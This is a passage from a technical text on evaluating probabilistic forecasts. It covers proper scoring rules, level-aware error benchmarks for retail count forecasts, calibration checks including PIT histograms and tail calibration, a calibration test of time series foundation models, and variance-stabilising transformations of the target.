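In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score again ranked the perfect forecaster first, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. However, the uninformed forecaster scored almost as well as the perfect one, at 0.019. In the economic data, the flexible autoregression again mostly scored better, by 0.018 to 0.026 for high inflation in the current quarter, but the differences between models were generally less significant than with the ordinary CRPS.

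Weather researchers now use the method widely. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) applies it to heavy rain and describes earlier work in which human meteorologists had a better threshold-weighted squared error than automated guidance on temperature extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a variant that measures potential skill, the score a single-valued forecast could reach if it were converted well into a predictive distribution. The ranking of AI and physics-based models changed little as the threshold rose, and the AI models had higher potential skill on record-breaking events. This fits the earlier finding that the dispute over weather records was partly about how to score a single forecast, but it does not show that the AI models' raw forecasts reach record values.

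Threshold weighting can also mislead when the threshold is so high that no observations exceed it. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed above the threshold, so the forecast with the thinner tail automatically scores better. In samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that as the threshold rose, tests based on the weighted score increasingly favoured a normal forecast over a better one with a heavier tail.

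Weighting also discards information. When one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test uses the ratio of their likelihoods, which is close to comparing their ordinary NLLs. In the simulations, the weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than the unweighted ones.

Even with plenty of data, an average score can fail to reveal a badly wrong tail. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) proves that a forecast with the wrong tail shape can have a weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. According to *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) extended this result to proper scores in general. Tail calibration therefore still needs a separate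 check, such as those developed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024).

### Errors that a perfect forecaster would make

After sorting by forecast, the analyst still has to decide how large an error is acceptable at each level. The table shows the errors of a perfect forecaster of Poisson counts.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | As a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% |
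| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |

As sales rise, the same forecaster looks worse by absolute error but much better by percentage error. Reading either trend as a change in forecast quality is a mistake that Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) call the naïve scaling trap in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*. They work for Blue Yonder, a company that sells retail forecasts and has applied for patents on their remedy.

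One study used data from the M5 competition, a public contest to forecast Walmart sales, to show how error measures can mislead when sales levels differ. For 853,720 combinations of product, store and day, it inferred from the recorded sales a set of rates that could have produced them, with sales following a Poisson distribution around each rate. Used as forecasts, these rates are equally good in every department by construction. Yet the mean absolute error was 0.90 in one food department and 0.24 in one hobby department. As a share of sales, the error was 37% for the food and 77% for the hobby goods. Both gaps arise because the food products sold 2.45 units a day on average and the hobby products 0.32.

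Their method compares each forecast with others of similar size. The analyst

1. sorts the cases into buckets by forecast, with about five buckets for each factor of ten;
2. computes the average error in each bucket;
3. computes the error that a perfect Poisson forecaster would make there;
4. grades the gap, and averages the grades over the buckets.

The grades need a rule for how much extra noise is acceptable at each level. Tichy and colleagues use variance = μ + fμ^1.5, where f sets the amount. At a forecast of 10, the variance is 10 for a "perfect" forecast, 26 for a "good" one and 136 for an "unacceptable" one. The choice of power matters a great deal far from 10. A "good" forecast of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 720, or 7%. If the variance at 10 were kept at 26, the power of 2 that describes overdispersed counts would give about 4,000, or 40%, and a power of 1 would give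 160, or 1.6%. Tichy and colleagues chose 1.5 as a compromise between independent and fully shared noise. It matched the M5 and supermarket forecasts over several orders of magnitude, but they have no firm theoretical reason for it.

Several real forecasting methods were rated on the M5 data by their ranked probability score (the CRPS for counts) divided by mean sales. A rating of 100% means the only error is Poisson noise. A gradient-boosted tree model scored 66%, averaging the last 28 days by weekday scored 57%, repeating yesterday's sales scored 41%, and forecasting the same number for every product scored 16%. Bias also needs to be checked by level. Repeating yesterday's sales had almost zero overall bias, but its bias rating was only 37% because it forecasts too much after an unusually good day and too little after a day without sales.

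The ratings reversed some conclusions about departments. With the tree model, the error as a share of sales was 57% for the food department and 66% for a household department, so the food forecasts appeared better. After allowing for the level, the household forecasts rated higher, at 76% against 65% for food.

Tichy and colleagues rated Blue Yonder's next-day forecasts for Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, on more than 250 million combinations of product, store and day in October 2023.

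| Product group | Mean absolute error | Error as a share of sales | Noise rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.72 | 37% | 89% |
| Ambient (kept at room temperature) | 1.01 | 58% | 80% |
| Non-food | 0.50 | 75% | 79% |

Percentage errors make non-food forecasts look twice as bad as fresh ones, while absolute errors suggest the reverse. The ratings differ by only ten points, so there is some room for improvement outside fresh food, but the gap is far smaller than either raw measure suggests.

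The Sainsbury's figures probably make the forecasts look somewhat better than they were. The researchers dropped unsold products that had a forecast of 20 or more, reasoning that they must have been out of stock because a Poisson product with that mean would sell nothing only twice in a billion days. This is sensible, but the rule selects cases by outcome, and real sales vary more than Poisson sales. Limited stock also cuts off high sales, which can make the measured error smaller than even a perfect forecast should produce. However, about one item in eight at Sainsbury's is bought in a pair or a larger group, which raises the variance above the Poisson value even for a forecaster who knows the true mean. A shop that sells bathroom tiles by the roomful would need a different benchmark.

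### Raw units or logarithms

Ranking rival models on the same cases is easier because the noise is the same for all of them, but the choice of score still determines how much the high levels count. For an ideal normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, so the score grows in proportion to the spread. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that the CRPS penalty for a mistake also grows in proportion to σ. If the forecast mean is wrong by the same small fraction of σ in every case, the expected penalty is proportional to σ² under squared error, proportional to σ under the CRPS, and independent of σ under the NLL.

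In the earlier hourly example, with standard deviations of 5 and 20, the peak tenth of hours would account for 64% of the total penalty under squared error, 31% under the CRPS and 10% under the NLL.

The choice of score can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A is 10 units too low in peak hours and perfect otherwise, while model B is 1.5 units too low in ordinary hours and perfect at peaks. Both have the right spread. A's errors add 0.14 to the average CRPS and B's add 0.11, so B ranks first. Under the NLL, A's errors add 0.013 and B's add 0.041, so A ranks first. Both scores are proper, but they rank the models differently because neither model is right everywhere.

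*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) proposes taking logarithms of both the forecast distribution and the outcome before computing the CRPS. The resulting score behaves like a percentage error but stays proper, because the transformation is fixed in advance. It also measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate of the epidemic. Suppose two forecasters predict cases four weeks ahead, and 10,000 cases occur. One overestimates weekly growth by 0.2 on the log scale, and the other underestimates it by 0.2. The first forecasts about 22,300 cases and misses by 12,300, while the second forecasts about 4,500 and misses by 5,500. The overestimate has more than twice the error on the raw scale, but the two errors are equal on the log scale.

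Bosse and colleagues tested the idea on the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams. They used seven models' forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 locations from March 2021 to December 2022, one to four weeks ahead. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS for forecasts that consist of quantiles.

A regression of the logarithm of the score on the logarithm of the median forecast gave a slope between 0.83 and 0.89 at every horizon, for both cases and deaths. If the score is proportional to the spread, this slope estimates the scaling exponent γ, and the spread of COVID-19 forecasts is much closer to proportional than to Poisson. Taking logarithms before scoring removed nearly all of the score's dependence on the median forecast. For case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000, the expected scores differed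 by a factor of about 2 after the log transformation and by a factor of more than 10 after a square root.

For any single forecast, the raw and log scales ranked the models in nearly the same order. When scores were averaged over many weeks and countries, the two rankings differed considerably. Raw-scale scores penalized models most for forecasting further growth after a peak had passed, while log-scale scores penalized them more for missing the start of a new wave, when case numbers were still low. On the log scale, one model that tended to overshoot moved up, and the Hub's simple baseline moved down because its intervals often reached zero, which made them very wide in relative terms. An ensemble of the submitted forecasts came first on both scales.

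Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. The size of this constant controls how much weight small places get. A constant of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight, while a constant of ten times the median count gave almost the same weights as the raw scale. The constant has little effect on values more than about five times its size. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, instead of computing the CRPS on the logarithms, gives an improper score. In their example, the true standard deviation on the log scale was 1, but a forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 0.9.

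### Scores that do not depend on the scale

The NLL has no such problem of scale, since taking logarithms of the target leaves the differences between models unchanged. Its drawbacks are that it needs a density, which forecasts made of samples or quantiles do not provide, and that it penalises a few extreme misses very heavily. Bolin and Wallin propose the scaled CRPS as an alternative. Written so that lower is better, it is

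SCRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the miss in units of the forecast's own spread, and the second penalises a wide forecast. Multiplying the forecast and the outcome by ten adds the same constant to every model's score, so the differences between models stay the same.

Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 values with volatility that changed over time and counted how often each score picked the true model over rivals with the wrong noise level. The scaled CRPS and the NLL did almost equally well, but the ordinary CRPS did considerably worse because the volatile periods dominated its average.

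The scaled CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the NLL for normal forecasts, because its penalty grows with the size of the miss, while the NLL's grows with the square. In one example, two models miss the same outcome by more than five standard deviations, and one of them is ten times sharper on a second outcome that both forecast correctly. The less sharp model scores better under the CRPS and the NLL, and the sharper one scores better under the scaled CRPS. An extreme enough outcome can still dominate the scaled CRPS. Bosse and colleagues also object that it lacks the simple interpretation of a relative error.

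A common shortcut is to divide a model's average score by a reference model's. Bolin and Wallin note that such skill scores are generally improper, although Bosse and colleagues consider the practice largely unproblematic. The threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on scale, which matters when pooling extremes from calm and stormy sites. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) combines threshold weighting with scale invariance for that case.

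### Matching the score to the decision

Giving every forecast equal weight is not always desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. A scale-invariant score would give a county of 1,000 people as much influence as one of a million, so each person in the small county would count for far more. Scoring forecasts on raw counts suits a health service that has to supply beds, while scoring them on logarithms suits one that wants early warning of a new wave.

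| Decision | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| How much stock to order, when each missing or unsold unit costs the same on any day | Pinball loss at the planned quantile, in units |
| How to prepare for demand above a fixed capacity | Threshold-weighted CRPS, averaged over all cases |
| Whether an outbreak or a new product is starting to grow | CRPS on the logarithms |
| Which model of the spread to adopt, when every case should count equally | NLL, or the scaled CRPS if there are outliers |
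| Which product group's forecasts to improve first | Errors by forecast bucket, relative to an achievable benchmark |

For the grid operator in the hourly example, a shortfall of 10 units at the peak costs much more than one of 1.5 units in an ordinary hour. Model B, which has the better CRPS, is therefore the better choice, and choosing model A for its better NLL would be costly. If the operator had to choose between models of the spread for many regions of different sizes, the raw CRPS would mostly depend on how well each model fit the largest region.

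## Is the reported spread right at every level?

A predictive distribution implies how large the errors should be, and an analyst can check this against the outcomes. An average over all forecasts can hide failures at some levels. In the hourly example, a constant band covers 90% of outcomes overall but only 39% in peak hours. To find such failures, the checks below use held-out forecasts at a single horizon, grouped by forecast value, as the earlier checks did.

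### Coverage and width

The simplest check is a count. The analyst

1. sorts the cases by forecast and divides them into buckets, choosing the boundaries before looking at the outcomes;
2. counts the share of outcomes inside, below and above the stated 90% interval in each bucket;
3. records the average width of the intervals in each bucket;
4. compares each gap from 90% with its standard error.

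Counting misses above and below the interval separately matters because a planner who stocks to the top of the interval runs out only when demand exceeds it. Width also matters, since intervals can reach 90% coverage and still be too wide to be useful.

The standard error of a measured 90% coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 4.2 percentage points for 50 peaks and 0.9 for 1,000. With 50 peaks, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily fall anywhere from 82% to 98%. That sample is enough to detect coverage of 39%, but a true coverage of 85% would often go unnoticed. Detecting 85% coverage four times out of five takes about 320 peaks.

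These figures assume independent cases. If the 50 peak hours come from ten heatwaves, and the forecasts in each heatwave succeed or fail together, the standard error is 9.5 points. Checking more buckets also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten buckets, a perfect forecaster has a 40% chance of at least one coverage figure outside its 95% range.

### Histograms of the probability integral transform

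The probability integral transform (PIT) can be used to check the whole forecast distribution, while coverage checks only one interval. The PIT is F(y), the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than the one that occurred, so an outcome at the 0.95-quantile has a PIT of 0.95. If the forecasts are calibrated, all PIT values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and their histogram is flat.

As *SimCast-S2S* (2026) explains for rainfall forecasts, a U-shaped histogram means the stated spread is too narrow, and a hump in the middle means it is too wide. A histogram that rises to the right means the forecasts are too low.

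Suppose the forecaster in the hourly example reports a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.9 for every hour, which is the correct figure for all hours together.

| Part of the PIT scale | Ordinary hours | Peak hours | All hours | If calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 2% | 31% | 5% | 10% |
| Each of the two middle tenths | 16% | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| Highest tenth | 2% | 31% | 5% | 10% |

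The histogram for all hours has a hump, which suggests that the spread is too wide. Narrowing every interval would make the forecasts for peak hours worse, because the histogram for those hours has a deep U shape, which suggests that their spread is already too narrow.

A histogram needs more data than a single coverage figure. With 50 peaks and ten bars, each bar should hold five cases on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so bars of one or nine cases are unremarkable. With this few peaks, five bars are easier to read than ten.

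Counts need randomised PIT values, because a single value such as zero can have a large probability. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) note in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that, without randomisation, even calibrated forecasts of such outcomes don't give uniform PIT values. For example, a Poisson forecast with a mean of 1 gives a day without sales a probability of 0.37, so the analyst draws that day's PIT at random between 0 and 0.37.

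Forecasts can be wrong every day and still produce a flat PIT histogram. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* uses a known example, the "unfocused" forecaster. The outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that varies from day to day. The forecaster mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by one unit, up on half of the days and down on the rest. The errors cancel across days, so the PIT values are exactly uniform. Grouping the days by forecast would reveal the errors. If the true means follow a standard normal distribution, outcomes average only 1.62 on days with a forecast mean of 2.

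### Stated spread against actual error

According to *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), calibrated uncertainty requires a flat PIT histogram and a stated spread that matches the actual error. The spread matches the error if the stated standard deviation divided by the RMSE is 1 in each bucket.

The forecaster who always reports 7.9 has a ratio of exactly 1 over all hours, but 1.58 in ordinary hours and 0.40 in peak hours.

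Many studies group cases by stated spread instead of by forecast. *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations* (2023), for example, uses 15 bins of ensemble spread. Plotting errors for these bins shows whether wider forecasts have larger errors. But if the spread is constant when it should grow with the level, all the cases fall into one bin and the plot can't show the problem, so the analyst also needs a plot that groups cases by forecast.

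Several details can distort the ratio:

- **Averaging.** *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) warns against averaging standard deviations directly. The analyst should average the variances and then take the square root. If half the cases in a bucket have a standard deviation of 10 and half have 30, the average is 20, but a perfect forecaster's RMSE is 22.4.
- **Few samples.** When the forecast is a set of N samples, the mean of the samples is itself uncertain, which adds 1/N of the variance to the squared error. With ten samples and a true standard deviation of 20, a perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 440 instead of 400 and a ratio of 0.95. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) subtracts the extra term.
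- **Bias.** A bias raises the RMSE, just as it raises the squared residuals in the formal tests. The forecaster should correct it instead of widening the intervals.

With 50 normal errors, the RMSE has a relative standard error of 10%, and heavy tails make it larger.

### Coverage given the predicted quantile

A planner who stocks to the 0.95-quantile needs that quantile to be right when it is high, not just on average. The matching check groups cases by the predicted quantile itself. Among all days with a predicted 0.95-quantile of about 400, sales should be at or below 400 on 95% of them. Forecasts are quantile-conditioned calibrated if

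P(Y ≤ q | q) = τ

for every probability τ, where q is the predicted τ-quantile. The forecaster with the constant standard deviation of 7.9 fails this check. In ordinary hours 99.5% of outcomes are at or below the stated 0.95-quantile, and in peak hours 74% are.

Resin and colleagues show that this condition implies uniform PIT values, but that the converse is false. Auto-calibration is stronger still. It requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes. Quantile-conditioned calibration is a practical compromise, though it requires a separate plot for each quantile.

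### A test of 14 pretrained forecasters

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) applied this check to 14 time series foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many series so that users can apply them to new series without further training. It used 55 data sets covering energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing.

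For each predicted quantile from 0.1 to 0.9, the researchers compared the share of outcomes at or below it with the stated probability, then averaged the absolute gaps over the nine quantiles. They calculated this error in three ways. For the pooled error, they combined all horizons before measuring the gaps. For the error by horizon, they measured the gaps at each horizon separately, and for the quantile-conditioned error, they also grouped cases by the value of the predicted quantile.

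The hypothetical example below shows how the three differ. Each cell gives the share of outcomes at or below the predicted 0.9-quantile, and all cells cover the same number of cases.

| Horizon | Low predicted quantile | High predicted quantile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| One week | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 90% |

The pooled error is zero because the errors at the two horizons cancel. The share is 4 points too high at one horizon and 4 points too low at the other, so the error by horizon is 4 points. The quantile-conditioned error is the average of 2, 10, 14 and 6, or 8 points. Splitting the groups further never lowers the error, because the absolute value of an average cannot exceed the average of the absolute values.

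The table gives the errors of some of the models, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of data sets where conditioning on the predicted quantile revealed a statistically significant extra error.

| Model | Pooled | By horizon | Quantile-conditioned | Significant extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 82% |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 69% |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 57% |
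| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 63% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 45% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 49% |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 49% |

Moirai-Large has the lowest pooled error of the 14 models, but several others have a lower quantile-conditioned error. Sundial's 80% intervals contain only 40% of outcomes, so its main fault is visible without grouping.

The step from the third column to the fourth exaggerates the hidden fault, because some patterns appear by chance in any fine grouping. The researchers measured this effect by randomly reassigning the hits and misses among series. Noise accounted for roughly half of the step for the first four models in the table, and about two thirds on data sets with fewer than 50 forecasts. Still, the extra error was significant in 65% of the combinations of model and data set, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

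### What happens at high forecasts

The study also examined cases where a small pooled error hid significant errors. The next table compares the fifth of cases with the lowest predicted quantiles to the fifth with the highest. Every figure in it should be 10%.

| Model and data | Below the 0.1-quantile: lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Above the 0.9-quantile: lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
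| Moirai-Small, hourly air pollution | 2% | 26% | 12% | 9% |
| Chronos-T5-Small, traffic speed | 15% | 22% | 29% | 4% |
| Moirai-Base, daily electricity | 8% | 17% | 14% | 5% |
| TiRex, weekly electricity | 6% | 12% | 11% | 4% |

When the models predicted high values, outcomes fell below the lower quantile too often but above the upper quantile no more often than they should. If the spread were only too narrow, there would be too many misses on both sides. The forecasts were too extreme at both the high and low ends, so pulling high forecasts down would help more than widening their intervals.

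The study's method favours finding this pattern because it estimates the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise but never fall. In the hourly example with a constant standard deviation, the share below the 0.95-quantile falls from 99.5% in ordinary hours to 74% in peak hours. The fitted curve would be flat at 97%, hiding the shortages at the peak. It would reveal the same forecaster's error at the 0.05-quantile, where the share rises from 0.5% to 26%. An analyst who cares about shortages should therefore also use plain buckets.

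Repeated values can also distort the measure, such as the zeros that make up 79% of one data set of car parts sales. At night, a perfect solar power forecast has every quantile at zero, so all outcomes count as covered at every quantile level and the forecast looks badly calibrated.

### One correction for all levels

The researchers also tested whether a simple correction, isotonic recalibration, repairs these faults. It relabels each predicted quantile with the share of past outcomes that fell below it. If 16% of outcomes fell below the stated 0.1-quantile, that quantile becomes the 0.16-quantile. In each of the 42 data sets with at least 50 forecasts, they fitted the correction to the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested it on the rest.

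The error by horizon fell for 62% of the combinations of model and data set. On average, the pooled error fell by 37%, the error by horizon by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The part of the error that appears only after conditioning on the predicted quantile hardly changed, going from 4.1 to 3.8 points in the air pollution case.

Models with large overall faults improved most. Pooled error fell by 51–62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and by 9–24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. For Chronos-2 on daily Seattle traffic data, coverage of the 90% intervals rose from 77% to 91%.

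The correction is limited because it applies one relabelling to every forecast. The study proves that after any such relabelling, the error by horizon is still at least half the amount by which it originally exceeded the pooled error. Relabelling can also lower coverage where it is already too low. In the hourly example, it would narrow the stated 90% interval from ±13.0 to ±10.1, which corrects the overall coverage but cuts peak coverage from 48% to 39%. Corrections that depend on the level avoid this, and a later section covers them along with conformal methods.

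### Do these tests measure peaks?

An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared five foundation models with ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each data set. The data were hourly review counts, daily sales, glucose levels, heart rates, crime reports and monthly patent counts.

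On every data set except patents, the foundation models had pooled errors of 1 to 8 points, compared with 6 to 12 for N-BEATS and 13 to 20 for ARIMA. On patents, all the models had errors of 15 to 26 points. Adler and colleagues concluded that foundation models are better calibrated than the baselines and not systematically over- or underconfident.

The two studies are compatible. The better models in the November 2026 test also had pooled errors of about 5 points, and the test's larger errors appeared only after finer grouping. Adler and colleagues pooled all 64 steps of each forecast and did not group cases by forecast level, so errors at high and low levels could cancel out.

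Neither study measures calibration specifically at peaks. The tail check by Adler and colleagues uses the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles of all forecasts, which describe the edges of each predictive distribution on both quiet and busy days. The November 2026 study groups forecasts by predicted value but averages over all the groups. If coverage at one quantile fell from 90% to 50% in the top 2% of forecasts, the study's calibration error at that quantile would rise by only 0.8 points. High predicted values are also not always the ones that matter, since congestion in the traffic data means low speeds.

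The November 2026 study ran four of the models on more extreme quantiles. At the 0.99-quantile, the error by horizon was 0.9 points for Moirai-Base and 1.1 for Chronos-2, compared with 4.2 and 4.6 at the 0.9-quantile. These errors are smaller, but an error of 1 point is as large as the 1% chance of exceeding the quantile. It may also be mostly noise, since even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of about 1.2 points at this quantile with 50 forecasts. The figures therefore cannot show whether these models' extreme quantiles are right.

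### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* offers a direct test for extremes. The analyst chooses a high threshold t and checks two things.

The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above a threshold t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. It should be close to 1. A ratio of 2 means that outcomes above t happen twice as often as forecast.

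**Severity.** For each outcome y above t, the analyst computes the excess PIT,

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the position of the outcome within the part of the forecast distribution above t. These values should be uniform. This check selects cases by outcome but does not penalise a perfect forecaster, because it applies the same condition to the forecast distribution.

Suppose the hourly forecaster predicts 400 units for every peak hour, with the usual standard deviation of 7.9 instead of the correct 20. The stated chance of exceeding 420 is 0.6%, but outcomes exceed 420 in 16% of peak hours, so the occurrence ratio for peak hours is about 28. Of the outcomes above 420, 63% have an excess PIT in the highest tenth, where a correct forecast would give 10%.

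A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. One who assigns the right total probability to floods but puts it on the wrong days passes the occurrence check, with a ratio of 1. That forecaster fails the severity check, because the forecasts for days when floods occur allow for too small an excess. A forecaster who states half the true probability at every value above t passes the severity check and fails the occurrence check.

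Ordinary calibration does not guarantee either result. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) constructs forecasts that have exactly uniform PIT values and the correct chance of exceeding a fixed threshold, but the wrong distribution above it. The threshold falls at a different point on the PIT scale for each type of case, so errors above it in one type can cancel errors in another in the pooled histogram.

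The same thing happens with real forecasts. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* tested one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 European stations in 2017 and 2018. It compared the raw output of a 51-member weather ensemble with two statistical corrections, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. Both corrections were well calibrated overall, and the logistic one had a CRPS about 1% better. But its tail was too light, and it badly underestimated extreme rain. Only the heavier-tailed correction was also well calibrated in the tail, so a forecaster who chose by CRPS would have picked the wrong method for flood warnings.

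The checks need many outcomes above the threshold. With k of them, the occurrence ratio has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, which is 20% for k = 25, 10% for k = 100 and 5% for k = 400. For the severity check, if the true excesses follow an exponential distribution and are 20% larger than forecast, a standard test of uniformity needs about 400 of them to reach significance at the 5% level.

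The rainfall study had 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. Its thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm were at about the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles, so roughly 2,400, 800 and 400 cases exceeded them. The severity test rejected even the best method at 5 mm and 10 mm, and the occurrence test narrowly rejected it at 15 mm (p = 0.04). These tests assume independent cases, but neighbouring stations often get heavy rain on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small.

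A shop with 1,000 days of sales has only about five days above the 99.5th percentile, too few for either check. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile gives about 100 exceedances, but the result then describes busy days instead of extreme ones. Pooling many products gives more usable exceedances if each product has its own threshold and they do not all peak on the same days.

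## When does transforming the target or choosing another error distribution help?

A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow at high levels can transform the target or change the error model. Transforming the target means forecasting a function of it that has the same spread at every level, such as its logarithm, and then converting the forecast back. Changing the error model means forecasting the target itself and specifying how its variance grows with its level.

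### Deriving the transformation

Let h be the function applied to the target Y. By the delta method, h(Y) has a spread of about h′(μ) × σ(μ) when Y has a mean of μ and a spread of σ(μ). This product is constant if h′(μ) = 1/σ(μ), so the variance-stabilising transformation is

h(y) = ∫ dy / σ(y).

If the standard deviation is c × level^γ, the transformation h(y) that roughly evens out the spread is proportional to y^(1−γ), or to log y when γ = 1 (proportional spread). This gives a square root for Poisson-like spread (γ = 1/2) and a fourth root for γ = 3/4. For the poisoned animals' survival times, where γ is 1.98, it gives almost exactly the reciprocal.

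The Box–Cox family, (y^λ − 1)/λ, includes all of these. Here λ equals 1 − γ, and the transform becomes the logarithm as λ approaches 0.

Variance functions that are not pure powers have their own transformations. For overdispersed counts, with variance μ + αμ², the transformation is asinh(√(αy)). The inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), is almost linear near zero and grows like a logarithm for large x. For the zinc readings, whose spread changes from constant to proportional to the level at around 5,400, the transformation is asinh(y/5,400).

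### Zeros and negative values

Zeros rule out the plain logarithm, and a square root stabilises the variance of small counts poorly. In 1948 the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed 2√(y + 3/8) for Poisson counts. The standard deviation of the transformed counts approaches 1 as the mean grows. At a mean of 4 it is already 1.00, against 1.11 for 2√y, but it is only 0.85 at a mean of 1 and 0.34 at a mean of 0.1. Daily sales of a product that sells once every ten days are mostly zeros, and any transformation maps all the zeros to the same value.

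Many analysts use ln(1 + y) instead, but the spread of the transformed values can still depend on the mean. For Poisson counts, the standard deviation of ln(1 + y) rises from 0.21 at a mean of 0.1 to 0.49 at a mean of 1, then falls to about 0.3 at a mean of 10.

Electricity prices can be negative as well as zero. Researchers usually subtract the median price a, divide by a robust measure of scale b, and take the inverse hyperbolic sine:

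z = asinh((price − a) / b).

With a = €60 and b = €30, a price of €500 is 14.7 units above the median and becomes 3.4, while −€60 becomes −2.1. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) uses this formula for six price areas and reports that the transformation removed almost all price spikes.

By the same derivation in reverse, this choice implies a spread proportional to √(b² + (price − a)²), which is smallest at the median price and grows in both directions. That suits markets such as Germany's, where the supply curve is often steep at both ends, but it forces the spread to grow symmetrically.

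### Back to the original units

An increasing transformation h preserves quantiles. Y is below some value exactly when h(Y) is below the transformed value, so exponentiating the 0.95-quantile on the log scale gives the 0.95-quantile in original units. Prediction intervals can be converted back the same way and keep their coverage.

If a forecast is normal on the log scale, exponentiating its mean gives the median on the original scale, which is lower than the mean. Suppose the logarithm of tomorrow's sales is normal with a mean of ln 100 and a standard deviation s of 0.5. Median sales are then 100, and the 90% interval runs from 44 to 228. The mean is 100 × exp(s²/2), or about 113, because the high outcomes lie further from 100 than the low ones.

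A forecaster who wants the median can use 100. A buyer who adds up the forecasts for 1,000 such products gets 100,000 units, although expected sales are 113,000, and the shortfall does not average out. The square-root transform causes much less bias. For a Poisson count with a mean of 100, squaring the average square root gives about 99.75.

If the log-scale errors are not normal, the forecaster can use the smearing correction, which multiplies the exponentiated forecast by the average of exp(residual) over past cases, using log-scale residuals. The correction doesn't assume a particular shape for the errors, but it assumes that their distribution is the same at every level. Suppose the errors' standard deviation s is 0.3 for low forecasts and 0.6 for high ones. The correct factors are 1.05 and 1.20, but smearing over equal numbers of both gives 1.12, which makes low forecasts 7% too high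 and high forecasts 6% too low. Computing the factor separately for groups of similar forecasts avoids this. The correction is also sensitive to outliers, since a single residual of 4 among 200 cases adds about 0.27 to the factor.

The inverse hyperbolic sine has the same problem. If z is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the mean price is a + b × sinh(m) × exp(s²/2). With the values above, m = 1.5 and s = 0.5, simply inverting the forecast gives €124, while the mean is €132. *Econometric modelling and forecasting of intraday electricity prices* (2018) notes that researchers often ignore this or assume that the transformed values are close to zero, where the function is nearly linear. That assumption is weakest at price peaks. *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices* (2024) instead draws many scenarios from the forecast on the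 transformed scale and inverts each one. These form a predictive distribution in euros, which gives the mean and any quantile.

### Stating the variance instead

Medina, Kreutzmann and colleagues transform the target in *The R Package trafo for Transforming Linear Regression Models* because this lets an analyst keep the familiar linear regression. Choosing another error distribution instead leaves the target on its original scale, so the model forecasts the mean directly and its forecasts don't need converting back.

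Weighted least squares is the simplest version. It minimises the sum of (y − μ)²/σ²(μ), so a miss of 20 units counts for less where misses of 20 are normal. Generalised linear models extend the idea. The analyst chooses how the mean depends on the features, often through a logarithm so that the mean stays positive, and chooses a variance function V(μ). Each coefficient β then solves

Σ (y − μ)/V(μ) × ∂μ/∂β = 0.

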